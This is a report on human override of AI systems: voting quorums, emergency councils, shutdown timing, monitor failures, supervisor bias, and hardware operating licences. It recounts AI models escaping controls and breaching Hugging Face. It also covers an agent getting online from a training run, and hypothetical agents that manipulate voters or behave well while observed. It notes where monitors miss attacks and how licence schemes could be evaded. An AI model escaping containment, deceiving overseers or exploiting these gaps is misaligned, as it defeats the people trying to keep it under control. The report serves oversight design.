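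A shared error can also undo the protection against needless stops. Suppose one false alarm in a hundred is a forgery good enough to convince every voter. With five votes needed, the share of false alarms that cause a stop then rises from 6 in a million to about 1%, which is more than 1,600 times as high.

Such errors may become more likely as organisations come to rely on the same AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that failures may be correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. For example, seven key-holders in seven countries may all ask the same model whether an alarm is real.

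Attackers can also make several key-holders fail together by targeting them directly. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a theft of about $50 million in October 2024 from Radiant Capital, a lending service on several blockchains. The attacker used compromised hardware wallets, the devices on which signers keep their keys. A council contained the theft in just under two hours, and the compromised signers lost their role about four and a half hours later. Key-holders are less likely to fail together if they use different equipment and sources of information and work for different employers.

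### When nobody can be trusted to count

So far a reliable device has counted the votes, but a system that runs on many computers may not have one. Each computer keeps its own record, and they all have to agree on whether the group has ordered a stop. A faulty or malicious computer can send "stop" to some of the others and "run" to the rest. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease that compares the computers to generals planning an attack, some of whom are traitors. To agree despite f faulty computers, a group needs at least 3f + 1 computers in total.

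The bound exists because up to f of the n computers may never reply, so each must be ready to decide after hearing from n − f. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members. If all the shared members could be traitors, they could lead one group to decide "stop" and the other "run". So n − 2f must be larger than f, which means n must be larger than 3f. With four computers and one traitor, any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of them honest, but with three computers, two groups of two may share only the traitor.

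This bound applies when messages can be delayed for an unknown time, or when the computers cannot prove who sent a message. If messages arrive promptly and carry signatures that nobody can forge, fewer computers are enough. The bound also doesn't apply when a trusted device counts valid keys. The quorum must then be larger than f, so that traitors cannot act alone, and no larger than n − f, so that they cannot block everyone else, which takes only 2f + 1 people. Seven key-holders with a trusted counter can tolerate three traitors, while seven computers without one can tolerate two. But the counter is a single target, like the control plane that Kang and colleagues propose.

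### What token votes show about independence

Blockchains solve the agreement problem among thousands of computers, but that doesn't make the people who govern them independent of one another. Researchers can measure that independence separately. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) vote with tokens on a blockchain, where programs count the votes and usually carry out the result. Anyone can buy tokens, and holders can delegate their votes to someone who follows the proposals more closely. Most DAOs manage money or financial software, so they are only an indirect guide to the control of AI, but many of their votes are public, which is rare among companies.

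The most recent figures come from *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), which examined 54 DAOs as they stood on 5 October 2026. All had a market-traded token and were listed on Tally, a blockchain voting platform. In the 52 with usable data, the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes, and the ten largest together held a median of 98%. In the median DAO, it took two delegates to reach half of the delegated votes. Median turnout on recent proposals was 4.3% of all tokens.

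Quorums, which are meant to ensure broad agreement, did not reliably correct this. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the distribution of votes, the largest delegate could meet it alone. In another 11, the quorum was larger than all the votes that holders had delegated, so nobody could reach it until more holders delegated theirs.

These figures do not prove that anyone has captured a DAO. A proposal that meets its quorum may still need a majority, and a large delegate may vote the way thousands of small holders want. But one person can control several delegate accounts, so real concentration may be higher than the figures show. Only 25 of the 54 DAOs had completed a vote in the previous year, though the pattern among those was similar. The sample also leaves out organisations that vote only off the blockchain.

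Concentrating votes in one of the seven key-holders makes the group miss more emergencies and stop the system by mistake more often, even though all seven still vote and each is as careful as before. Suppose one holds 42% of the votes, the other six split the rest equally, and stopping the system takes more than half. The largest holder then needs only one ally, and without the largest holder, all six others must agree. The group stops the system in 85.2% of real emergencies, compared with 96.7% when votes are equal and four are needed. False alarms cause a stop 1.3% of the time, about 70 times as often as with equal votes.

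Earlier research also found concentrated votes and low turnout. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese et al., 2025) reviews a study of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power. It also reports average participation of about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations. A separate study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.54% of them, project insiders held enough votes on average to decide alone.

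Some of the concentration comes from the rules themselves. In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari (2026) identifies registering tokens, staking them (locking them up) and delegating votes as mechanisms that help to concentrate voting power, though designers introduced them to improve security or participation. Delegation, for example, spares holders the work of reading every proposal, but it also gives a few delegates control of their votes.

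An outsider can also buy a quorum if votes are traded on a market. In mid-2024 a trader known as Humpy built up a large holding in Compound, a lending service, and used it to pass a proposal that directed part of the service's reserves to a vault the trader controlled. Balietti and colleagues report that many members saw this as an attack, although the proposal went through the normal voting process. Secret sharing would not have helped, because it protects a key only while the holders refuse to sell their shares.

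### The theft that a community reversed

A decentralised community can still override its own system. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in the program that ran The DAO, a fund on Ethereum, and drained a large sum from it. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026), the loss was big enough to threaten Ethereum itself. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave people time to debate.

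Some wanted to leave the theft alone, on the principle that the code was the law and the ledger unchangeable. Others wanted to alter the ledger to return the investors' money. In July, developers released software that did this, and most of the network adopted it. This change of rules is called a fork. A minority refused and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

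Nobody had the authority to order the fork. The people who ran the network's computers each chose which software to install. Ballandies and colleagues conclude that how unchangeable a blockchain is depends on its community as well as its code. But the override worked only because the thief could not move the stolen money for weeks, and it bound only those who accepted it. Investors could ignore the ledger they disliked, but an AI system that a minority kept running could go on doing harm whatever the majority decided.

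Ballandies and colleagues want DAOs to coordinate robots and other machines, with people able to "pull the plug". They admit it is unclear how to guarantee this in practice.

### Emergency councils

Many blockchain systems now give a small group, rather than the whole community, the power to pause a program or freeze funds in a crisis. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains in which 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes.

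Elem and Talmon collected 705 thefts and failures from 2016 to 2026, and verified the timing and outcome of 52 interventions. Fixed groups of key-holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident. Councils with a defined emergency mandate took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes of the whole community took days to weeks. The five votes had the highest success rate, at 88%, compared with 54% for the nine council actions and 38% for the 38 actions by key-holders. But the votes mostly recovered money later, sometimes after a smaller group had already frozen it, so their higher success rate doesn't mean that they are better at stopping a theft.

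Elem and Talmon choose between such arrangements by adding up the expected costs of each. The first is the standing cost of the power itself, since users may distrust a system that a few people can freeze. The second is the expected cost of incidents. For each type of incident, they multiply its probability by its cost, which is the sum of the damage before containment (hours to containment times damage per hour) and the disruption that the intervention causes.

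If a theft drains $1 million an hour, key-holders who need half an hour to respond limit the loss to $0.5 million, a council that needs 75 minutes limits it to $1.25 million, and a three-day vote allows a loss of $72 million. If such a theft happens once every ten years on average and the disruption is the same either way, choosing the council over the key-holders costs an extra $75,000 a year. That is worth paying if users value the council's wider membership at more than this. The formula suits thefts better than existential risks because it assumes that damage builds up steadily and doesn't account for a point after which no response can help.

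Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, splits control between a council that can act quickly and a slower vote. In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Arbitrum's Security Council, which can act if nine of its twelve members sign, froze the roughly $71 million that had reached the network. The theft took place over a weekend. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the freeze came late on Monday 20 April, after law enforcement supplied information about the thief's identity. Releasing the money requires a separate decision by Arbitrum's wider governance.

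The council's method shows how broad such powers can be. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly replaced a core program with a version that could impersonate the owner of an account, used it to move the stolen funds to a frozen address, and then restored the original. In replies on Arbitrum's forum, members mostly praised the result. But several pointed out that there are no published criteria for when the council may do this, and one noted that nothing in the method limits it to recovering stolen money.

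A high quorum gives some protection against abuse but makes the council less dependable. If each of the twelve members would sign with probability 0.8 in a real emergency, the council has only a 79% chance of getting nine signatures in time, and four refusals or absences can block action. A council with a narrower power, such as ordering a pause that ends after a day, could safely require fewer signatures.

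Emergency powers can also be missing when people need them. Balancer, a trading service, had built some of its pools so that the power to pause them expired after a fixed time. When an attacker struck in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools but could not pause those whose time had run out. In September 2021, members of Compound approved an upgrade with a bug that handed out tokens by mistake. Madhwal and colleagues note that a pause cannot undo payments already made, and that the repair had to go through the same slow approval process as the faulty upgrade.

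An emergency power that never expires is also dangerous. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which has repeatedly renewed a general state of emergency since 1948, partly because other laws have come to depend on it. Madhwal and colleagues recommend judging an emergency power by what it can affect, what triggers it, who holds it, how long it lasts, and whether others can review or reverse its use.

### Paying to authorise or halt an agent

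Token votes favour the wealthy, and councils leave most people out. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) proposes a model meant to let everyone affected by an AI agent decide whether it runs. The model divides time into periods, and each verified person can spend a special currency to authorise the agent for the next period or to halt it. The agent has none of this currency, and nobody can spend it directly on computing power.

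The model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each produce (5 × 2)² = 100 units of support, while one objector who gives 36 produces 36 units of opposition. The objector gives more than the five supporters combined (36 against 20), but the agent runs because its support is broader.

Support must also reach a minimum level and exceed opposition by a set margin. The margin is larger for starting an agent than for keeping it running. Suppose it is 50 to start and 20 to continue. The example agent has a lead of 64, so it starts. If one supporter drops out, support falls to 64 and the lead to 28, which is enough to continue but not to start. If a second drops out, the lead is zero and the agent must halt. Chandra and colleagues describe the gap between the margins as tilted towards safety. The gap does prevent rapid switching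 on and off, but it also lets a running agent continue with less support than a new one would need.

A successful vote gives the agent a budget of computing power, which grows with the winning margin, up to a ceiling that contributors cannot raise. The budget is issued as a signed licence with an expiry date, and the chips stop when the licence runs out. If the vote fails, contributors get their money back, with a bonus for those who committed early. The company that runs the agent also posts a bond, which goes to the people harmed if an outside review confirms the harm. In return, the company's liability is limited to the bond as long as the agent stays within its licence.

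Chandra and colleagues prove that people whom the agent harms never gain by funding its authorisation. Its supporters have the matching incentive only if they value the agent at least as much as their contribution plus the early bonus. Otherwise, a supporter might profit from a failed vote. The main theorem, that the result follows the breadth of support, also assumes that people know how much others value the agent. Chandra and colleagues have not tested the model with real voters.

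The square-root rule depends on each contribution coming from a separate person acting independently. If the objector splits the 36 units among three accounts, opposition becomes (3 × √12)² = 108, which outweighs the five supporters. Checking identities would stop fake accounts, but the objector could get the same result by giving 12 units each to two real friends. Chandra and colleagues leave both problems to other systems. Their design also depends on trusting whoever holds the key that signs licences and whoever judges whether the agent caused harm, since a chip can record how much computing an agent used but not whether it hurt anyone.

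Low turnout would weaken the model, as it does DAOs. The model suits agents with a clear community, a measurable outcome and mistakes that people can reverse, such as one that allocates power on a city's grid. Chandra and colleagues exclude weapons, general-purpose chatbots and any agent that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For those, they say, an independently certified safety limit must override the vote. Whoever certifies that limit therefore makes the important decision about existential risk. The model also offers no emergency stop, because a halt is a pause for review that begins only when a period ends.

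Chandra and colleagues regard manipulation as the main unsolved problem. Unlike a bridge or a park, a capable AI agent might persuade people to pay for it. It could behave well while people form their opinions, or campaign for itself, and then receive more computing power from the vote it influenced. Tying payments for harm to verified outcomes reduces the reward for a good image but does not remove it. An agent that talks to every voter can also sway all of them at once, and the square-root rule magnifies the effect. If the agent in the example persuades five more people to give 4 each, its support rises from 100 to 400.

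## How a human override works, from first warning to a stopped system

A quorum rule determines who may order a stop, but the order helps only if it takes effect in time. A human override has six steps. First, a person or a monitoring program notices that the system is behaving dangerously. Someone decides whether to intervene and, if so, gives the order, which staff or machinery carry out. Operators then confirm that the system has stopped, and recover by repairing the damage and deciding whether to restart it.

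### The deadline

Let T be the time between the start of the dangerous behaviour and the moment its harm becomes irreversible. An override works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to order + time to carry out < T.

The sum excludes confirmation, because checking that a system has stopped does not help stop it. Confirmation matters when a stop fails, because operators can try again only if they learn of the failure before T runs out.

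Suppose an AI agent that maintains a hospital's databases begins copying patients' records to an outside server. After 20 minutes it finishes copying and publishes the file, which nobody can recall, so T is 20 minutes. A monitoring program notices the copying after 2 minutes, and giving and carrying out the order to stop takes 1 minute. The table compares a hospital that reviews the alarm before stopping the agent with one that pauses the agent first.

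| Step | Review, then stop | Pause, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Minute 2 | Minute 2 |
| Decide | Minute 32, after a 30-minute human review | Minute 2, under a rule that people set beforehand |
| Order and carry out | Minute 33 | Minute 3 |
| Result | 13 minutes too late | 17 minutes to spare |
| Human review | Over before the agent stops | Minutes 3 to 33, with the agent paused |

Faster monitoring would not solve the first hospital's problem, because its review alone takes longer than 20 minutes. The review would have to take less than 17 minutes, and an average below that is not enough. If review times follow an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, a team that averages 15 minutes still misses the deadline with probability e^(−17/15), or 32% of the time. Requiring several signatures adds delay, because the order is complete only when the last signer needed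 has replied. The blockchain emergency councils that Elem and Talmon studied would usually have missed this deadline too.

The second hospital responds faster, but each false alarm stops its agent for half an hour before anyone has looked. Monitors for rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and that it catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one safe session in a thousand. It then averages about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones a day, so only one alarm in 12 is real. If each alarm pauses a single session, the disruption is small. If all the sessions belong to one training run and each alarm pauses the whole run, ten half-hour pauses take up to 21% of the day.

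OpenAI uses the pause-first order for some models that work alone for long periods. A monitor checks everything the model has done so far and can pause the session and alert the user to examine it. This is fast, but it leaves the review to the user, who wanted the task finished.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call judged that the evaluation did not need to stop. The override failed at the decision stage rather than at detection.

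In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a stricter procedure. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text it produces) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

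In June, staff could let the evaluation run because the activity did not seem bad enough to stop it. Under the new procedure, any remaining doubt about an alert of this severity leads to a pause. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have given security staff over a day's warning of the break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and it covers only the warning, not the later steps needed to stop the system.

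The two half-hours can add up to an hour, so the procedure suits dangers that develop over several hours but would fail in the hospital example. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the second half-hour.

A real case followed within weeks, when an agent reached the public internet from a training environment on 20 September (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The company noticed the problem well within its target time, but the run continued for about two hours beyond the half-hour that the August procedure allows for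 review.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models across its research computers. *Control Room* gives a maximum of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. There is little delay once someone decides to stop a model, but noticing a problem and making that decision take as long as before.

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can't assume that an alert will end the conversation that triggered it. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that for some kinds of request the system can send an alert but does not end the conversation, and that it does not monitor certain other requests.

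### What monitors and supervisors miss

If the monitor never raises the alarm, the speed of the later steps doesn't matter. Axios reports that the AI company Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. Running it again would help with the 12, but even many more runs would probably not reveal the 20. The non-profit evaluator METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed.

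People who supervise the system are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that follow. People make an error of commission when they accept wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In 2022 Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people were mostly unable to do what the policies expected of them. Green also argued that the promise of human oversight made faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifted blame from the agencies that chose them to the staff who operated them. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight worked before they adopted the algorithm.

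Later research supports part of this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, and three studies that tested experts on realistic tasks found only a weak effect. Participants may therefore have accepted bad advice because they had no reason to check it. Someone guarding a dangerous AI system has a strong reason to check advice, at least until a long run of false alarms weakens it.

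The effort an override takes also affects whether people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they thought well of AI. If a company requires a written justification for stopping a model but none for letting it run, its staff will probably let it run too often.

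*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, so a figure measured on one population may be a poor guide to how another will behave. The experiment gave every participant advice to accept or reject, so it could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because nothing prompts them to. These errors are more dangerous for an override because a supervisor may be looking at a screen that shows no problem.

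It is also unclear how time pressure affects supervisors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, calls the evidence ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. It also recommends a strict measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. Without that first answer, a researcher can't tell whether the machine caused the error or the person would have been wrong anyway.

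Designers can ask supervisors to commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, whereas explanations from the machine can increase it unless they make its answer easy to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge an AI system they knew to be mostly correct, and concludes that providing meaningful help is not simple. Independent judgment also takes time, which reviewers have in the hospital that pauses the agent first.

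### Deciding before anyone knows the cause

A careful supervisor may still not know what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes four exercises in which players advised the US president during a simulated cyberattack. The attack turned vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems against the public and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the first half of each two-hour session, the players did not know who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

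Players in every session argued over who was responsible, because the answer determined what they should do. If China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time.

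The players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents similarly calls for at least one containment measure that staff can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause. People can decide much faster how to contain a danger if they don't wait for information they need only to punish those responsible or make repairs.

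The players doubted that the United States could carry out a mass shutdown of connected machines. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest ones, but did not know which those were, who could reach them, or what else would fail as a result. Many of the machines might come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would also need. In two sessions, players worried about the security and civil-rights implications of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

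Faced with a fast-moving danger, the players in these exercises spent much of their time on attribution, and they had no plan ready for a shutdown that several of their options required. Their behavior is more useful evidence than the scenario, which can't show how likely such an attack is or how fast it would spread because RAND wrote both into it. Only 17 of the roughly 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were research analysts.

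### Between running and shutdown

Operators usually have milder options than switching everything off. They can apply several in turn, starting with one that is quick and easy to reverse.

| Response | What operators do | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | Limit how many actions it takes per minute | Harm grows with the number of actions | The harm continues at a lower rate |
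| Remove a capability | Withdraw its access to money, a network or a tool | The danger depends on that access | The system may have another route |
| Suspend it | Freeze its work and keep its memory | Nobody yet knows what is wrong | Everything that relies on it must wait |
| Fall back | Return to an older version or to manual control | The fault is new | The older version may share the fault |
| Shut it down | End every running copy | Milder measures may not hold | Users lose the service, and investigators may lose evidence |

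Slowing a system lengthens T, so an override that would have been too late can still work. If the hospital's monitor cuts the agent to a tenth of its normal speed at minute 3, the remaining 17 minutes of copying take 170 minutes, and the deadline moves from minute 20 to minute 173. That leaves enough time for even a 30-minute review. Slowing the system helps only if the harm depends on volume, because a single message that reveals how to build a weapon is harmful at any speed.

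Responses also vary in how much of a system they affect. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. It also blocks the credentials an agent needs to continue. Narrow stops disrupt less, so staff may be more willing to use them early, but they require someone to know where the trouble is. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall notes that a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their products.

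### When a sudden stop does harm

Machine builders have long distinguished between cutting the power and bringing a machine safely to a stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the equipment cuts power to the moving parts immediately. In category 1, it uses power to stop them and then cuts the power. In category 2, it stops them and leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks.

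A controlled stop can make a machine safe sooner than cutting its power at once. A heavy saw blade can spin for a minute or more after its motor loses power, but a controlled stop can use the motor as a brake. In the dam example from the start of this report, if operators cut off the AI system halfway through a release, the gates stay open and the flood continues. The designers have to decide beforehand what the gates should do when the system stops, and provide another mechanism that can move them.

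Software can leave things half done too. An agent moving money between two accounts may have taken it from one and not yet paid it into the other. A controlled stop would let it finish that transfer, save a record of its work and hand any open tasks to a person. An AI system driving a car should pull over before it switches off.

A controlled stop gives the system more time to act. That is harmless if the fault is a bad sensor, but a system working against its operators could use that time to do more damage. One precaution is to have separate software perform the shutdown within a fixed limit of perhaps ten seconds, then cut the power whatever state the work is in. This limit counts towards the time needed to carry out the stop.

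The harm from a sudden stop grows as more people depend on the system. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. A hospital that has replaced its night-time schedulers with an AI system, for example, can't bring them back in ten minutes. Players in the RAND exercises were unsure how their emergency measures would affect the economy, and asked for estimates that nobody had prepared.

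### Confirming the stop and restarting

After ordering a system to stop, operators need independent evidence that it has. The chips' power use and the traffic leaving the network are better evidence than a status message from the agent. Large models are especially hard to check because, as Stan notes, they run in data centres around the world that engineers design to keep working when any one part fails, and some of these centres may be outside the company's control. Software that restarts crashed programs could also restart one that operators have just killed, so they would have to disable that feature first or keep watching long enough to see whether the program returns.

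Restarting a system calls for more caution than stopping it, because no deadline forces the decision. Microsoft recommends making repairs in stages, with criteria for entering and leaving each stage, a named owner, and a period of close observation afterwards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on the most advanced models. OpenAI regards full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal it has not reached. After the September incident, it decided not to resume training the model involved.

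A sensible design therefore lets one person pause a system but requires several to restart it. This also limits the damage from a mistaken pause, if the people who can restart the system are awake and reachable.

### Whether an automatic stop is still a human override

When a monitor pauses an agent at minute 3, it applies a decision someone made earlier about which behaviour should cause a pause. People therefore still have some control over both machines, even though no one has decided anything about that particular agent. Similarly, a fire door that closes when it detects smoke carries out the building owner's decision even if the owner is asleep.

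Still, an automatic stop counts as human override only if an authorised person sets the threshold, can order a stop when the monitor detects nothing wrong, and controls the restart. If the system can change its own threshold or restart without permission, it ultimately controls whether it runs. The September incident shows why a person must be able to order a stop. The automatic stop failed, and the run ended because staff could still end it by hand.

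The case is harder when the monitor is itself an AI model. Its owners can't list in advance everything that will trigger a pause, so they rely on it for judgment as well as speed. The monitor may also share blind spots with the model it watches, which is a common-cause failure. Reviewers can also slip into the behaviour that Green criticised. If 11 out of 12 alarms are false, a reviewer may learn to press "resume" without reading. A person would then still approve the decision, but with very little judgment.

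For harms that unfold within minutes, however, the alternative is usually no override. People can keep real control over such systems by setting the rules, testing them and reviewing what happened, but not by approving each stop.

### The price of stopping

Even if a kill switch works, people may be reluctant to use it. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who co-wrote its exercise report, told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" for using one, even where building it is trivial. Stopping a system costs its owner money and may let competitors get ahead. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research in Berkeley, added that the people in charge might have to decide before they have all the information.

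Suppose a pause costs a company $2 million, and letting a real danger continue would cause $1 billion of harm, of which the company would have to pay $100 million. Pausing is worthwhile for society if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds $2 million ÷ $1 billion, or 0.2%. For the company, the threshold is $2 million ÷ $100 million, or 2%. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the company can expect to save money by ignoring it, but doing so exposes everyone else to an expected loss of $9 million. The gap is widest for existential risks, since no company could pay for the harm or would survive to be sued.

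OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows that real stops are expensive. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. In mid-August, its largest planned training runs of one kind were still on hold. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the incident cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring will continue to use roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The company accepted the expense and delays only after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The decision of 27 June suggests that a first warning is much less persuasive.

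A rule that staff must pause when in doubt helps because nobody has to defend the expense during an emergency. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. Engineers can also limit how much work an abrupt stop loses. A training run that saves its progress every ten minutes loses at most ten minutes of work. Outside rules can narrow the gap between the two thresholds by making companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

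*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. These shutdowns would take up about 0.002% of the year, but five minutes without AI could be serious for a hospital that had no substitute. Drills would show which services lacked a substitute and whether the stop reached every machine. A scheduled drill wouldn't test whether anyone notices a danger or dares to act on it, because everyone would know the date in advance.

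## Hardware that runs only while permission is renewed

A drill can show that a stop order missed some machines, but it can't stop them. Engineers can avoid this problem by making systems stop by default, so that each one halts unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Trains have long used the same idea, with brakes that come on if the driver lets go of a handle.

Requiring renewed permission has the greatest advantage over sending a stop order when someone wants to keep the system running. The owner of a data centre can unplug the cable that carries a stop order, and an AI system that had taken over the network could block the order too. If the chips need fresh permission to run, unplugging the cable also cuts off the permission. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch,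 because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

### From licence to halt

The method relies on digital signatures. An issuer, such as a regulator or the chip's manufacturer, signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Small circuits called security blocks sit inside the AI chip, with the public key built into their wiring. To renew its permission, a block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer, usually through the chip's owner. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and the number, then adds to a stored allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops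 the part of the chip it controls. Switching the chip off resets the allowance to zero.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who reads its contents cannot use them to sign new licences. The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so it does not rely on a clock that the owner could slow down, but a one-day licence can last ten days if the chip runs at a tenth of its normal speed.

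None of this requires a constant internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips can check licences offline and that couriers can deliver renewals.

When permission expires, a chip can also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its performance. A three-month training run would then take 25 years. But 100,000 chips at 1% still do the work of 1,000 at full speed, which may be enough to run an already-trained dangerous model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes continuous control of a chip's speed, on the grounds that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and disrupts other work on the same machines.

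### Three designs

The term "operating licence" comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip, which would block the chip unless its software and, where required, its licence were up to date. The main purpose was to enforce export controls. If a company had obtained chips illegally, for example, the manufacturer or regulator could refuse to renew their licences. CNAS suggests starting with software updates for exported chips, then making tampering visible to inspectors, and only later trying to make it impossible.

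Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Because this processor would handle everything that goes in or out, it could enforce narrower rules than a simple on-off licence, such as requiring approval only for training runs above a certain size. It would also block the AI chip if the owner failed to install regular updates, perhaps every three months. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

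A guarantee processor can't detect how people use the results of the computations it monitors. If a chip is searching software for weaknesses, for example, the processor can't tell whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. A developer could also split a large system into several smaller models that each stay under the limit, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable.

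Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* is meant for a global emergency, and he would favour it only if he became convinced that legal liability was not enough. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip, and could run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military affiliation, all signed each week. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and Buterin expects the nuisance of getting online every week to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to it.

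The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not authorise one chip without authorising them all. A government can exempt its own military from a law that shuts down AI, but exempting it from this scheme would be much harder.

A shared signature can't include each chip's own random number, however, so chips need another way to recognise old signatures, which Buterin does not specify. If signatures were simply numbered and each allowed a week of running time, an owner could leave a chip switched off for a year, save 52 signatures, and run it for a year after the pause began. A secure clock that kept running while the chip was off would prevent this.

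### How long a licence should last

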